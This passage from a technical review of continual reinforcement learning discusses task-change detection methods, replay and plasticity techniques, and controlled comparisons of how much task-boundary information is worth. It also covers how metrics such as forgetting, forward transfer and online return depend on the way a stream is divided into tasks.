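The most informative comparison is with the single Gaussian process, which is the same method without task inference. Inference helped little in cart-pole but greatly in Half-Cheetah, where the mixture's rewards with the two torso weights were 36.11 and 34.14, compared with 2.70 and −21.26 for the single model. No baseline received the true task labels, so the results do not show how much inference errors reduced the reward.

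This approach depends on the dynamics changing. The models predict how the state will change, not the reward, so they could not be used to detect the swap of goals in the grid. Wrong assignments also occurred in the driving task, possibly because the other car's routes overlapped. Prediction with a Gaussian process requires more computation as data accumulate, so the agent keeps only 1,300 to 1,800 representative points for each model.

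Dick and colleagues designed their method, SWOKS, to detect changes in rewards as well. Every 240 steps, it measures the distance between the latest 240 records of actions, rewards and network features and records from about 30,000 steps earlier. It then compares the last 125 of these distances with the 125 before them, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from different distributions. It signals a change if a difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in 1,000 tests.

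After an alarm, the agent tries its stored policies one at a time. It keeps the first policy whose results are statistically indistinguishable from that policy's earlier records, and creates a new one if none match. Failing to find a difference does not prove that two tasks are the same, but Dick and colleagues consider it reasonable to treat them as one.

Running so many tests would produce frequent false alarms, so SWOKS multiplies the older distances by 1.1 before comparing them. In a test with four tasks that differed only in their rewards, raising this factor to 1.4 made the method misclassify tasks 2, 3 and 4 as task 1.

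With the standard setting, SWOKS appeared to learn all four tasks over five runs, while a task-free competitor could not maintain its performance on all of them. The competitor used one policy for all tasks, whereas SWOKS had a separate mask (a selection of network weights) for each task it detected, so the result supports combining detection with separate policies but does not isolate the value of detection. In a three-task maze test, SWOKS mistook task 2 for task 1 without harming performance, and correctly identified task 3 even though the agent never learned to solve it. An evaluation should therefore report both labelling accuracy and reward, because one does not reliably indicate the other.

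Dick and colleagues also compared SWOKS on Half-Cheetah with MBCD, which trains an ensemble of networks to predict the next state and reward, then applies a cumulative-sum test to their predictions. MBCD gave similar tasks the same label. This can help an agent transfer what it has learned, but it lowered performance here. 3RL, which uses recurrent memory instead of labels, levelled off with a policy that worked fairly well on every task. Each task in this test lasted 40,000 steps, which is shorter than the 50,000-step pause listed for SWOKS, so it is unclear how SWOKS could have responded to every change.

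Trying stored policies takes longer as their number grows. Dick and colleagues regard this as unavoidable when tasks look identical. If a reward may be in any of four corners, the agent has to visit the corners to find it. With 20 stored policies and one episode for each, the agent could try only half of them during a 10-episode task.

### Detected boundaries in supervised and language-model streams

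Two studies from 2026 help show what detected boundaries can add, although neither involves reinforcement learning. *LargeMonitor* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses supervised image streams and applies a cumulative-sum test to features from a frozen vision model, so the learner's own training does not disturb the signal. When the test raises an alarm, the learner temporarily changes how many training updates it makes per batch.

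When Yuan and colleagues added the detected boundaries to an existing method with 2,000 stored images, its average accuracy over the stream rose by 1.84 percentage points to 80.00% on CIFAR-100 and by 3.75 points to 51.86% on ImageNet-R. The CIFAR-100 gain is smaller than the variation between runs. With no stored images, final accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 64.70% to 63.06%. Good detection brought only modest and uneven gains, at least with this simple response. In the stream with gradual shifts, only the largest vision model detected every change without delay. A frozen vision model would not help in the grid, because the grid looks the same before and after a swap.

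*Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FiUni, a method that infers tasks in a stream of text for a language model. FiUni compares statistics of each batch's activations and gradients with those of earlier batches, then reuses an existing set of adjustable weights, expands it or creates a new one. On a 15-task stream with an eight-billion-parameter model, FiUni averaged 75.99% accuracy, compared with 74.18% for the best competitor that received task boundaries. With a smaller model, it averaged 68.3%, below the 70.0% of one competitor that received them. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not measure how much knowing the boundaries helps.

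FiUni's task boundaries often differed from the boundaries between datasets. For example, when the stream moved from Yelp reviews to Amazon reviews, FiUni kept using the weights it had created for Yelp. Counting this as a missed boundary would penalise the method for sharing weights between two very similar tasks.

### Learning without detection

Replay can reduce forgetting without a signal that the task has changed. CLEAR, introduced in *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (2018) and tested in CORA, trains on a mixture of new and replayed experience. It corrects for the difference between the current policy and the older one that chose the stored actions. It also uses behavioural cloning to discourage the current policy from drifting from the stored behaviour.

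The weakness of this approach is that stored experience can become stale. *Same State, Different Task* (2021) points out that CLEAR's buffer can contain the same state and action with different rewards from different tasks. CLEAR corrects for older policies, but not for changed rewards. Behavioural cloning can make the problem worse by favouring actions that used to be right.

The grid shows how this could happen. Suppose an agent enters goal A in all 50 episodes of the first task and in the first 10 after the swap. Its buffer then holds 50 rewards of +1 and 10 of −1 for that step, which average 0.67. If half of its training data is fresh and half comes from the buffer, the average reward for the step is −0.17, although the true value is now −1. Once the agent starts to avoid goal A, it collects no more fresh rewards there. Replay then pulls the estimate back towards 0.67, which could send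 the agent to the wrong goal again.

This problem mostly doesn't arise with Atari games because each game looks different, so the old and new rewards belong to different observations. When tasks look alike, a smaller buffer discards stale rewards faster, but the agent also forgets older skills sooner.

Reservoir sampling fills the buffer in proportion to task length, so after 10,000 steps of one task and 90,000 of another, only about 10% of the buffer comes from the shorter one. Pathmanathan and colleagues compared several buffers on simulated control tasks, with eight runs in most cases. Agents that kept only recent experience adapted well to new tasks but quickly forgot old ones. A buffer based mainly on reservoir sampling favoured the longest task. Dividing the buffer equally among detected tasks best preserved performance on a short first task. Detection errors do limited harm here, since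 a false alarm only gives one task two shares of the buffer.

Continual backpropagation addresses loss of plasticity instead of forgetting. It keeps a running score for each hidden unit, based on the size of the unit's output and outgoing weights. At every step, it replaces a tiny fraction of the units, choosing those with the lowest scores, with new random ones. The new units' outgoing weights start at zero, so they do not disturb the network's output at first. The method also protects new units from replacement until they have had time to become useful. At a rate of one in 10,000 per step, a layer of 1,000 units would replace one unit every ten steps.

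This keeps part of the network ready to learn whenever a change comes, but it does not protect old skills. A unit that mattered only for an earlier task may contribute little to the current one, and the method may then replace it. An agent that has to return to old tasks would also need replay or some other protection.

The remaining option is to update at fixed intervals, as the permanent–transient method does when it has no boundary signal. To match the average delay of seven episodes in the cumulative-sum example, the updates would have to come every 14 episodes, or three to four times in each 50-episode task, which is too often for a full reset. Scheduled restarts and sliding windows, which discard all but the most recent data, also work without detecting changes. According to Gerogiannis and colleagues, both depend on tuned settings that encode knowledge of the changes, so they can leak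 the task schedule to the agent, as a tuned update interval can.

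## Measuring what the boundary information is worth

To find out how much of a new method's lead comes from the boundary signal, an experimenter can run the method and a baseline on the same tasks with different levels of boundary information and see how the performance gap between the two methods changes.

### Four levels of information

The full comparison has four runs: one with no signal, one with boundaries reported by a detector, one with the true boundaries, and one with the true task identities. The scores in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

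| What the agent receives | New method | Baseline | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Detected boundary | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| True boundary | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| True identity | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 |

With the true boundary, the new method leads the baseline by 0.12. Without any boundary signal it leads by only 0.03, so 0.09 of the lead depends on the signal. The baseline also has to be run both with and without the signal, because the signal helps both methods. It raises the new method's score by 0.14, which is more than the method's whole lead, but it also raises the baseline's by 0.05, which leaves the same difference of 0.09.

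The comparison would be more misleading if only the new method had the signal, because its lead would then appear to be 0.72 − 0.55 = 0.17. *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) describes a paper which reported that a method that always had the task identity substantially improved on competing methods that worked without it.

In this example, the detector recovers half of the 0.14 that the true boundary adds to the new method, so a perfect detector would add another 0.07. Task identity helps the baseline much more than it helps the new method, so the new method's lead over it shrinks to 0.06. This would suggest that the new method already gets some of the benefit of a task label without being given one.

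The 0.09 is less certain than any single score because it combines four of them. If each score has a standard error of 0.02 and the runs are independent, the standard error of the 0.09 is 0.02 × √4 = 0.04. The 95% interval is then about 0.01 to 0.17, so the signal might account for almost none of the gain or for all of it. Using the same random seeds and task orders in every row can reduce this uncertainty, because computing the difference for each seed cancels some of the variation that the runs share.

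The rows of the table should differ only in the information the agent receives. Every run should have the same number of weights and the same buffer size. A multi-head network for ten tasks has ten output layers, so the version without a task label should also have ten, with some other way of choosing between them. Every run should use the same number of environment steps, including any exploratory moves a detector makes. Each cell of the table needs its own hyperparameter search with the same number of trials, because hyperparameters chosen with the signal present would put the runs without it at a disadvantage.

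In the first row, a method that cannot run without the signal needs a substitute, such as a timer, so the measured value of the signal depends on how good the substitute is. In the last row, the agent needs the label during training as well as at test. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) points out that a label at test does not help a learner that never received one in training. Such a learner has had no chance to learn what "task 3" refers to.

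It is also worth doing a run in which the agent receives the usual number of signals, but at random times. If the new method scored 0.70 in this run (another invented number), most of the benefit would come from consolidating or resetting now and then, and very little from knowing when the task changes.

### An early control on Atari

Kirkpatrick and colleagues included part of this comparison when they introduced EWC, the method that penalises changes to important weights. Their agent played ten Atari games, drawn at random from those that a DQN plays at human level or better. The games came in random order, and each could appear several times. At regular intervals, the researchers tested the agent on all ten games without letting it learn from the tests. Each game counted as 0 for random play and 1 for human-level play or better, so the maximum total was 10.

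The agent did not receive the name of the game, so it inferred the game with a hidden Markov model, in which the game is a hidden state that produces the observations. It kept a separate model of the observations for each game it had recognised, and added a new model when the new one explained recent data better than the existing ones. The agent used the inferred game to select a replay buffer and a small set of game-specific weights. Agents with EWC learned to play several games, while agents without it never learned more than one and their total score stayed below 1.

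As a control, Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave the EWC agent the true task label instead of having it infer the task, and they describe the improvement as "only modest". Errors in inference therefore did little harm to this agent's performance. The comparison does not include a run without any task label, true or inferred, so it does not show how much the agent gained from having labels at all. The gap between true and inferred labels might be much larger on *Continual World*, where an observation does not reveal the task as an Atari screen does.

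### Image classifiers with and without the label

Research on image classifiers had a similar problem with comparisons, and van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, measured its size. They split MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each, and trained networks on one task after another. They then tested the networks in three ways:

- In task-incremental learning, the network receives the task label and chooses between the two digits of that task.
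- In domain-incremental learning, it receives no label and says only whether the image shows the first or the second digit of its pair, which here means even or odd.
- In class-incremental learning, it receives no label and has to choose among all ten digits.

The table gives average accuracy in percent over 20 runs. Generative replay trains a second network to produce images like those of earlier tasks and mixes these images into the training data.

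| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 87.19 | 59.21 | 19.90 |
| EWC | 98.64 | 63.95 | 20.01 |
| Generative replay | 99.50 | 95.72 | 90.79 |
| Training on all tasks so far | 99.66 | 98.42 | 97.94 |

EWC and generative replay are less than one percentage point apart when the network is given the task label. Without the label, they are 32 points apart on the even-or-odd question and 71 points apart on the ten digits, where EWC does about as well as a network that recognises only the last two digits it learned. An unprotected network with the label scores 87.19%, while EWC without it scores 63.95% on the even-or-odd question, so the label improved accuracy more than EWC did here.

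The calculation from the invented example also applies to these scores. EWC's lead over the unprotected network is 11.45 points with the label and 4.74 without it on the even-or-odd question, so more than half of the lead depends on the label. Generative replay's lead instead grows from 12.31 to 36.51 points without the label, so an evaluation that always supplied the label would have missed most of its advantage.

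These drops reflect a change in the question as well as the loss of the label. Random guessing scores 50% in the first two tests and 10% in the third. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) reports the same comparison on ten tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes. EWC's accuracy fell from 76.34% with the label to 21.65% in the domain-incremental test. A network trained on all ten tasks at once has no earlier tasks to forget, but its accuracy also fell, from 78.78% to 46.85%, so much of EWC's drop reflects a harder question.

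The networks also lacked the task label only at test. In both studies, training had clear task boundaries, and EWC used them to calculate its penalty. A method can therefore get a domain-incremental result even if it would fail without a boundary signal. Van de Ven and colleagues recommend that papers on this scenario state whether the learner had labels or boundaries during training.

Many reinforcement-learning evaluations resemble the domain-incremental test, since the agent has to act well but does not have to name the task. They differ from it when two tasks require different actions for the same observation. An image of a 4 is always labeled even, but the right goal in the six-by-six grid depends on the current rewards, so protection against forgetting is not enough.

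### Memory against labels

Caccia and colleagues built an agent called replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning (3RL), which uses memory instead of the task label. It extends SAC, the actor-critic algorithm used in *Continual World*, with a recurrent network that summarizes the last 15 steps of observations, actions and rewards for the actor and the critic. The agent also replays experience from earlier tasks.

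The experiments used two sequences of robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. CW10 consists of the ten Continual World tasks with one million steps each, and MW20 consists of 20 tasks with 500,000 steps each. Every method ran with eight random seeds. The baselines included replay without a task label, replay with the label as an extra input, and replay with a separate output layer for each task.

A multi-head network has the task label and additional output layers, both of which a plain network lacks. To separate their effects, Caccia and colleagues added a control that has one output layer per task but no label. It uses the actor layer that is most confident about its action and the critic layer that predicts the highest value. If the ordinary multi-head network does better than this control, they attribute the difference to the task information, because both networks have the same capacity. The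 comparison does rule out capacity, but the difference also depends on how reliably confidence identifies the right layer. A better selection rule would make the label look less valuable. The control also requires knowing the number of tasks in advance.

3RL had the highest success rate on both sequences, beating the task-agnostic baselines and the task-aware ones, including the multi-head network, which had the most weights. In the first version of the paper, Caccia and colleagues give two reasons for finding this surprising. Task-aware agents have weights reserved for each task, so they should forget less. They are also given the task's identity from the first step of a test, while 3RL has to use part of the episode to infer it.

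On MW20, 3RL also matched a version of itself trained on all 20 tasks at once. Researchers commonly treat such joint training as an upper bound for continual learners, and no other method matched its own jointly trained version.

Several explanations are possible. Caccia and colleagues suggest that a label encourages an agent to memorise one solution per task, while an agent without a label has to learn how to adapt, and can adapt faster to related tasks. In 3RL, they found less conflict between the weight changes from different training samples. Across methods, more conflict was associated with lower success (correlation −0.75). This fits their explanation but does not show that the reduced conflict caused the better results.

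They also ruled out two simpler explanations. Adding a third layer to the networks lowered every method's performance, so the baselines did not do worse because their networks were too small, at least with the settings used. The recurrent network is also not better at learning robot tasks in general. When each of the ten tasks had its own agent, adding the recurrent network reduced performance by 8.2% on average.

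The result is weaker evidence about labels than about memory, because 3RL both lacks the multi-head baseline's label and adds a memory. A fair test of the label would compare two recurrent agents, one with it and one without. Caccia and colleagues tried a recurrent multi-head agent on CW10 and found no benefit. But they did so before they began limiting the size of each weight update, which they needed to do for stable training, so the run gives little indication of how the combination would perform under the final settings.

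The baselines also leave some doubt, because PackNet, which did well on Continual World, was not among them. The learners also struggled with a newer version of Meta-World, which has rewritten rewards and three times as many observation variables. On CW10, the continual learners managed only four of the ten tasks. Caccia and colleagues mostly used settings from earlier work because a wider search would have taken too much computation. They also concede that inferring the task in Meta-World may be fairly easy.

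### The boundary inside 3RL's replay

3RL's training code uses boundary information because it keeps current and old experience in separate buffers and moves experience from the current buffer to the old one when a task ends. It also needs a count of the tasks so far, because on the nth task, 1/n of each training batch comes from the current buffer. By the 20th task this would be only 5%, so some runs guarantee the current task at least 20%.

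Caccia and colleagues acknowledge that keeping two buffers "requires, a priori, being task-aware". They add that an agent could get the desired effect without the boundary by sampling recent experience more often. This seems plausible, but that agent would need a separate run and its own row in the comparison. The published scores come from an agent whose policy receives no task label but whose replay uses a boundary signal. The replay baselines use the same scheme, so it gives 3RL no special advantage over them, but 3RL's scores may overstate what the agent would achieve with no signal at all.

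### What 80,000 small runs add

Caccia and colleagues also built a synthetic problem whose difficulty they could control. The agent moves through a space of 2 to 32 dimensions, and its reward is a single-peaked quadratic function of its position. Each task has its own function, but the maximum reward is the same for all tasks. The researchers varied the number of tasks from 2 to 256 and the training time from 2,000 to about one million steps. They made 82,160 runs with randomly chosen settings, about half of them continual and half with all tasks trained together.

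To measure robustness, they dropped the best and worst quarters of the runs and averaged the rest, which shows how a method does with ordinary settings. By this measure, 3RL ranked above replay with a label when training was short or the space had many dimensions, regardless of the number of tasks. To measure peak performance, they averaged the best 10% of the runs. They found no clear pattern in these averages across problems, and the choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method.

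So at least on this problem, careful tuning could remove much of the advantage over labelled agents. An experimenter who tries five settings per method might reach a different conclusion about the value of a label than one who tries five hundred. In one of the most challenging cases, with 32 tasks, 32 dimensions and a million steps, recurrent memory had the strongest association with high returns of any feature the researchers examined, even among the best runs. The task label had a weaker positive association. Separate output layers did so badly that the researchers left them off most of the graphs.

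### Hiding the ends of episodes

Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, shows that the same signal can matter a lot to one agent and little to another. The signal marks the end of an episode, and the task never changes. In the game of Catch, an episode ends when the ball reaches the bottom, and the ball and paddle return to their starting positions. Luo hid the signal from the agent but kept the physical resets. In some runs, the agent instead received an artificial signal at a fixed interval.

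The agents were A2C (which trains a policy together with a value estimate), the policy-gradient method PPO, DQN, and Disco103, a learning rule found by automated search. A score of 0 corresponds to random play and 1 to perfect play. Each result comes from 18 seeds. Luo tested the artificial messages on only two of the agents.

| Message that an episode has ended | A2C | PPO | DQN | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
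| At the real ends | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| Never | 0.0007 | 0.738 | 0.932 | 0.997 |
| Every 7 steps | 0.996 | not tested | not tested | 0.998 |
| Every 29 steps | 0.992 | not tested | not tested | 0.997 |
| Every 100 steps | −0.0003 | not tested | not tested | 0.998 |

Without the message, A2C played no better than chance, while the performance of DQN and Disco103 hardly changed. The message would therefore have seemed essential in a study of A2C alone and worthless in a study of DQN alone.

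The 29-step message is the most revealing because it came at the wrong times. The seven-step message gave exactly the same results as the real one, which suggests that episodes last seven steps. If so, only about one in seven of the 29-step messages coincided with a real ending. A2C still recovered almost completely, but it took about 103,000 steps to reach a set level of performance, compared with 34,000 when it observed the real endings.

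A likely explanation is how A2C calculates returns. It learns from short batches of steps, and at the end of each batch it adds its own estimate of all future reward, unless it receives a message that the episode is over. Luo's step counts imply batches of 29 steps, so a message every 29 steps would remove this estimate from every batch, while a message every 100 steps would leave most batches unchanged. If this is right, A2C needed something to stop errors in its value estimate from feeding back into its training, rather than information about when episodes ended.

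The size of the effect also depended on the game. In MinAtar's Breakout, hiding the end of each game lowered A2C's reward per step by roughly 8%, from 0.085 to 0.078.

Another of Luo's experiments does change the task, by reversing the effect of the agent's actions halfway through a run of Catch. The score is the average over the 87,000 steps that follow. A DQN with a 100,000-sample buffer scored 0.049, since the buffer was still full of experience from before the change. When Luo emptied the buffer at the switch, the score rose to 0.881. By this comparison, knowing the boundary raises the score by 0.832.

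A DQN with a smaller buffer of 28,672 samples scored 0.656 without a boundary signal, because new samples had replaced the old experience after a third of the remaining steps. Compared with this agent, the boundary signal adds only 0.225. This is a better estimate of the information's value than the gain over the large-buffer DQN, which includes the benefit of correcting a poor choice of buffer. Buffer size also determines whether DQN or Disco103 appears to adapt better. Disco103 scored 0.563, far above the large-buffer DQN but below the other two DQNs.

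Luo also emptied the buffer in runs where nothing changed. The agent scored 0.932, compared with 0.934 when the large buffer was left alone, so a false alarm would have barely lowered its score.

### When more information gives a lower score

Researchers often call a task-aware agent a soft upper bound for a task-agnostic one. An agent can always ignore a task label, so the best possible policy with the label is at least as good as the best possible policy without it. But experiments compare trained agents, and training may not find the best policy, or even one that ignores a useless label. 3RL benefited from memory, which the labelled agents lacked. On MinAtar, a multi-head network that received the task identity performed worse than the permanent–transient method, which did not receive it.

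In a second experiment by van de Ven and Tolias, the task label hurt performance because of where it entered the network. Each of the ten tasks applied a different fixed shuffle to the pixels of the MNIST digits, and the network had to recognise all ten digits in every task. The label selected an output layer in the usual set-up, and in another it switched off a fixed random set of hidden units for each task. The table gives accuracy in percent. Learning without forgetting trains the network to preserve its earlier answers.

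| Method | No label | Label selects the output layer | Label selects hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 78.51 | 81.79 | 90.41 |
| EWC | 94.31 | 94.74 | 96.94 |
| Learning without forgetting | 72.64 | 69.84 | 84.21 |
| Generative replay | 95.09 | 92.52 | 95.31 |

Generative replay lost 2.57 points and learning without forgetting lost 2.80 with the label at the output. When the same label acted on the hidden layers, both did better than their unlabelled versions. This is probably because the tasks differ in how the pixels are arranged, which affects the early layers, while the ten digits at the output stay the same. Separate output layers also prevent the tasks from sharing what they have in common.

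A measured gap shows the effect of only one way of using the information. From the first two columns alone, an experimenter might have concluded that the label was worthless for EWC and harmful for generative replay. If the labelled agent does worse than the unlabelled one, the cause may be how it uses the label, so the result doesn't show that the label has no value.

A useful check is to divide the available weights among the tasks and train a small separate network for each. These networks cannot forget, so an agent that is given the task label and shares weights across tasks should perform at least as well, but many perform worse. On CIFAR-100, van de Ven and colleagues obtained 76.83% with separate networks, 76.34% with EWC and 71.40% with generative replay, although the last two also had the label. Learning without forgetting reached 78.59%, which showed that sharing weights can improve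 accuracy.

Scrambling the task labels at test time also helps show whether the agent uses them. If the score barely changes, the agent has learned to ignore the labels, and a small gap doesn't show how much a better design could gain from them. If the score collapses, the agent relies on the labels, and a low score with the correct ones points to a problem in training, such as output layers that each start from scratch. The experimenter can then try supplying the label as an input, in the hidden layers, or alongside a recurrent memory, within the same tuning budget as the other rows.

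A positive gap needs the same scrutiny. It may come from the extra output layers that the labelled agent receives, which the unlabelled multi-head control is meant to test. It may also come from a weak substitute for the boundary signal in the unlabelled run, as with DQN's oversized buffer. To measure how much an agent loses without boundary information, an experimenter should therefore compare the best labelled agent with the best unlabelled one, after putting equal effort into improving each.

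## Scoring runs when the division into tasks is a choice

Researchers usually score a continual-learning run by its average performance, forgetting and forward transfer. All three depend on how the experimenter divides the stream into tasks, even if the agent never received a boundary signal. An abrupt switch is an obvious place for a task boundary, though an experimenter can still count two similar tasks as one. When the stream changes gradually, there is no obvious place to put a boundary.

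### Continual World's formulas

*Continual World* supplies the definitions that most later work follows. Suppose a run has N tasks of Δ steps each, so that it lasts T = NΔ steps, and let pᵢ(t) be the success rate on task i at step t. Average performance is the mean over all tasks, usually reported at the end of the run:

P(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ(T).

Forgetting compares success on a task at the end of its own training with success at the end of the run:

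Fᵢ = pᵢ(iΔ) − pᵢ(T), F = (1/N) Σᵢ Fᵢ.

The last task always contributes zero to the average, because its training ends when the run does. *ACCRUE* (2026), a study of continual learning for robots, leaves that task out and divides by N − 1. This makes the average about 5% larger with 20 tasks and 50% larger with three.

Under the *Continual World* formulas, final average performance P(T) plus forgetting F equals the average success rate on each task right after training on it. On the 20-task sequence, a network without a continual-learning method had a final average performance of 0.05 and forgetting of 0.73, so its success rate averaged about 0.78 right after training, and it then lost almost all of that. The baseline that kept all its past experience had forgetting of only 0.07, but its final average performance was 0.12, so it had averaged only about 0.19 right after training and had little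 to forget.

Forward transfer measures how quickly the agent learns a task compared with an agent that learns it from scratch:

FTᵢ = (AUCᵢ − AUCᵢᵇ) / (1 − AUCᵢᵇ).

AUCᵢ is the average success rate on task i during its training, and AUCᵢᵇ is the same average for the agent that starts from scratch. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, forward transfer is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The overall score is again the mean over tasks.

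The denominator gives easy tasks a lot of weight. According to *How to Find and Reuse Policies for Continuous Adaptation* (2026), AUC and forward transfer can therefore rank methods differently. Suppose agents starting from scratch average 0.2 on one task and 0.9 on another. A method that averages 0.5 and 0.9 on these tasks has a higher mean AUC than one that averages 0.3 and 0.95 (0.70 versus 0.63), but lower forward transfer (0.19 versus 0.31).

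### One run with two forgetting scores

Suppose an agent learns task A, then a similar task A′, then a different task B. The experimenter tests it after each stage and records these success rates:

| Tested on | After training on A | After training on A′ | After training on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A′ | not tested | 0.8 | 0.7 |

With three tasks, forgetting is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for A and 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 for A′. The average over these two earlier tasks is 0.25.

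The experimenter could instead count A and A′ as one task and test it with equal numbers of episodes from each. Training on this task ends after A′, when average success is (0.6 + 0.8)/2 = 0.7. At the end of the run, average success is (0.5 + 0.7)/2 = 0.6, so forgetting is 0.10. The agent's behaviour is the same, but the formula no longer counts the fall on A from 0.9 to 0.6 because it happens within a task. If the experimenter also averages over the last task, as *Continual World* does, forgetting is 0.17 with A and A′ separate and 0.05 with them combined.

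The division into tasks also changes average performance. If final success on B is 0.9, the average is 0.70 with three tasks and 0.75 with two, because B counts for half of the score instead of a third.

Forward transfer changes because the comparison agent changes. With three tasks, the comparison agent for A′ starts from scratch, so any head start that A gives appears as positive transfer. If A and A′ are one task, the comparison agent also learns A before A′, so it gets the same head start and the benefit largely cancels out.

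Either division into tasks is acceptable. If A and A′ are the same packing job in bright and dim light, an operator may care only about the average success across both. But an operator who needs the robot to work in bright light should know that its success there fell by 0.4. Reporting the fall for each condition preserves this information however the experimenter divides the tasks.

### What online return measures

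Online return needs no cut. To compare runs of different lengths, an experimenter can divide the total reward by the number of steps:

average reward = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T) / T.

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) uses average reward for tasks in which the interaction never ends.

Suppose an agent in the six-by-six grid from the opening section collects −1 in each of the seven episodes it needs to adapt after each of the nine swaps, and +1 in every other episode. Its total over 500 episodes is 437 − 63 = 374. If the rewards swapped every 100 episodes instead, the same agent would collect 472 − 28 = 444. Online return therefore depends on how often the environment changes, so comparisons between agents are fair only on the same stream or on streams drawn in the same way.

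Online return also doesn't measure whether an agent retains skills it has not needed again. If task A never comes back, an agent that remembers it perfectly and one that has forgotten it can have the same online return. The usual measures, in contrast, can miss poor performance during learning, since an agent may collect very little reward while it learns and still score well in tests at the end of each task.

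| Measure | Question it answers | What the experimenter has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | How well does the final agent do across the tasks? | which tasks to count, and their weights |
| Forgetting | How much success on a task was lost after its training? | when each task's training ends |
| Forward transfer | Did earlier learning speed up later learning? | when each task starts and ends, and a comparison run |
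| Online return | How much reward did the agent collect while learning? | the stream and the length of the run |

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a continual learner has no separate test phase, because all its past experience is training and all its future experience is a test. They also have doubts about summed reward, because estimating its expected value would require repeated runs from the same starting point, which a world without resets doesn't allow.

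Bowling and Elelimy propose measuring regret in the situations the agent actually met. At each step, the evaluator compares the agent's expected return over a limited period with the return it could have expected after a fixed change to its policy, and then averages the differences. A positive average means that the agent would have done better with the change. However, two agents usually meet different situations, so the one with less regret is not necessarily better. Bowling and Elelimy accept that benchmarks which rank agents may still have to use expected return.

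*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) uses a measure between forgetting and online return. When a task returns, the measure compares reward over the first 20 episodes with reward over the last 20 episodes of the task's previous appearance. This requires no separate tests, but the experimenter must still decide what counts as the same task. The measure also mixes forgetting with the speed of relearning. In the grid, seven bad episodes followed by 13 good ones average 0.3, so measured forgetting would be 0.7 even if the agent had lost everything it knew about the task.

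*Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of forgetting that does not require tasks. It tracks whether a learner's predictions about future experience stay consistent with one another as the learner updates, and counts a loss of consistency as forgetting. The measure can detect forgetting before performance falls. But a learner can lose information that it never needs, so the measure supplements reward rather than replacing it.

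### Cutting the same stream in different ways

Korte and colleagues tested the effect of the division into tasks with two small neural networks. A student network learned to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path. The researchers divided this path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks. The student always received 10,000 training samples in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200. It made ten passes over one task's samples before moving to the next. After the last task, the researchers measured the student's error on every task and averaged the results over five students with different starting weights.

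With a finer division, the student's error was higher on the parts of the path least like the final task and lower on parts that resembled it, even if the student had met those parts much earlier. In runs with 50 tasks, reversing the task order also reversed this pattern, and shuffling the tasks removed it.

The division into tasks in this experiment affected training as well as scoring. With five tasks, the student learned from the teacher at only five points on the path and spent longer at each. The experiment therefore does not isolate the effect of re-dividing a finished run.

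For that case, Korte and colleagues predict that a learner whose update rule does not use the cut will keep the same loss and accuracy on each sample, though its forgetting and transfer may change. They do not test this, but it follows almost directly from the definitions, as the example with A and A′ shows.

Korte and colleagues also reviewed 14 benchmarks and training protocols to find out which properties of the stream each one specifies. Only LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, specifies which factors vary within each group of tasks, but it doesn't measure how much they vary. Only *Continual World* measures how related its tasks are, by reporting forward transfer between every pair, and that measurement depends on the agent used. No benchmark in the review varies how abruptly the data changes while keeping the presentation of the tasks fixed, or the reverse, so readers can't attribute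 a difference between two benchmarks to either property alone.

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, divided a real data stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gives roughly 31, 9 or 6 tasks. The stream holds 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider, recorded every ten minutes for 100 busy addresses. The experiment tested forecasting, not reinforcement learning, and a network used two days of data to predict one feature of the traffic in the next ten minutes. Lower scores are better in this table, and the errors are multiplied by 1,000.

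| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against forgetting | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Experience replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

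EWC has the highest error with 9-day tasks and the lowest with 44-day tasks. The 44-day cut shows a large increase in error for the unprotected network, but someone who used only the 9-day cut might conclude that the stream causes hardly any forgetting. Some differences between methods are very small, such as 26.95 against 27.04, and the results are reported without intervals over repeated runs, so the exact rankings are uncertain.

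The threefold rise in error at 44 days is also hard to interpret. Filat and colleagues divide the values to be predicted by the largest value in each task's training data, so changing the task boundaries changes the scale of the error. Methods tested with the same boundaries share a scale. As in the teacher–student experiment, changing the boundaries also changed the training, because the network learned one task at a time.

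### How sensitive a cut is to small shifts

Filat and colleagues propose a way to check a cut before training any model. They measure the distance between the data distributions of neighbouring tasks, and do the same for tasks further apart. These two collections of distances form a profile of the cut. They then move each boundary at random by up to one day and calculate how much the profile changes:

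D = √(0.5 D₁² + 0.5 D₂²).

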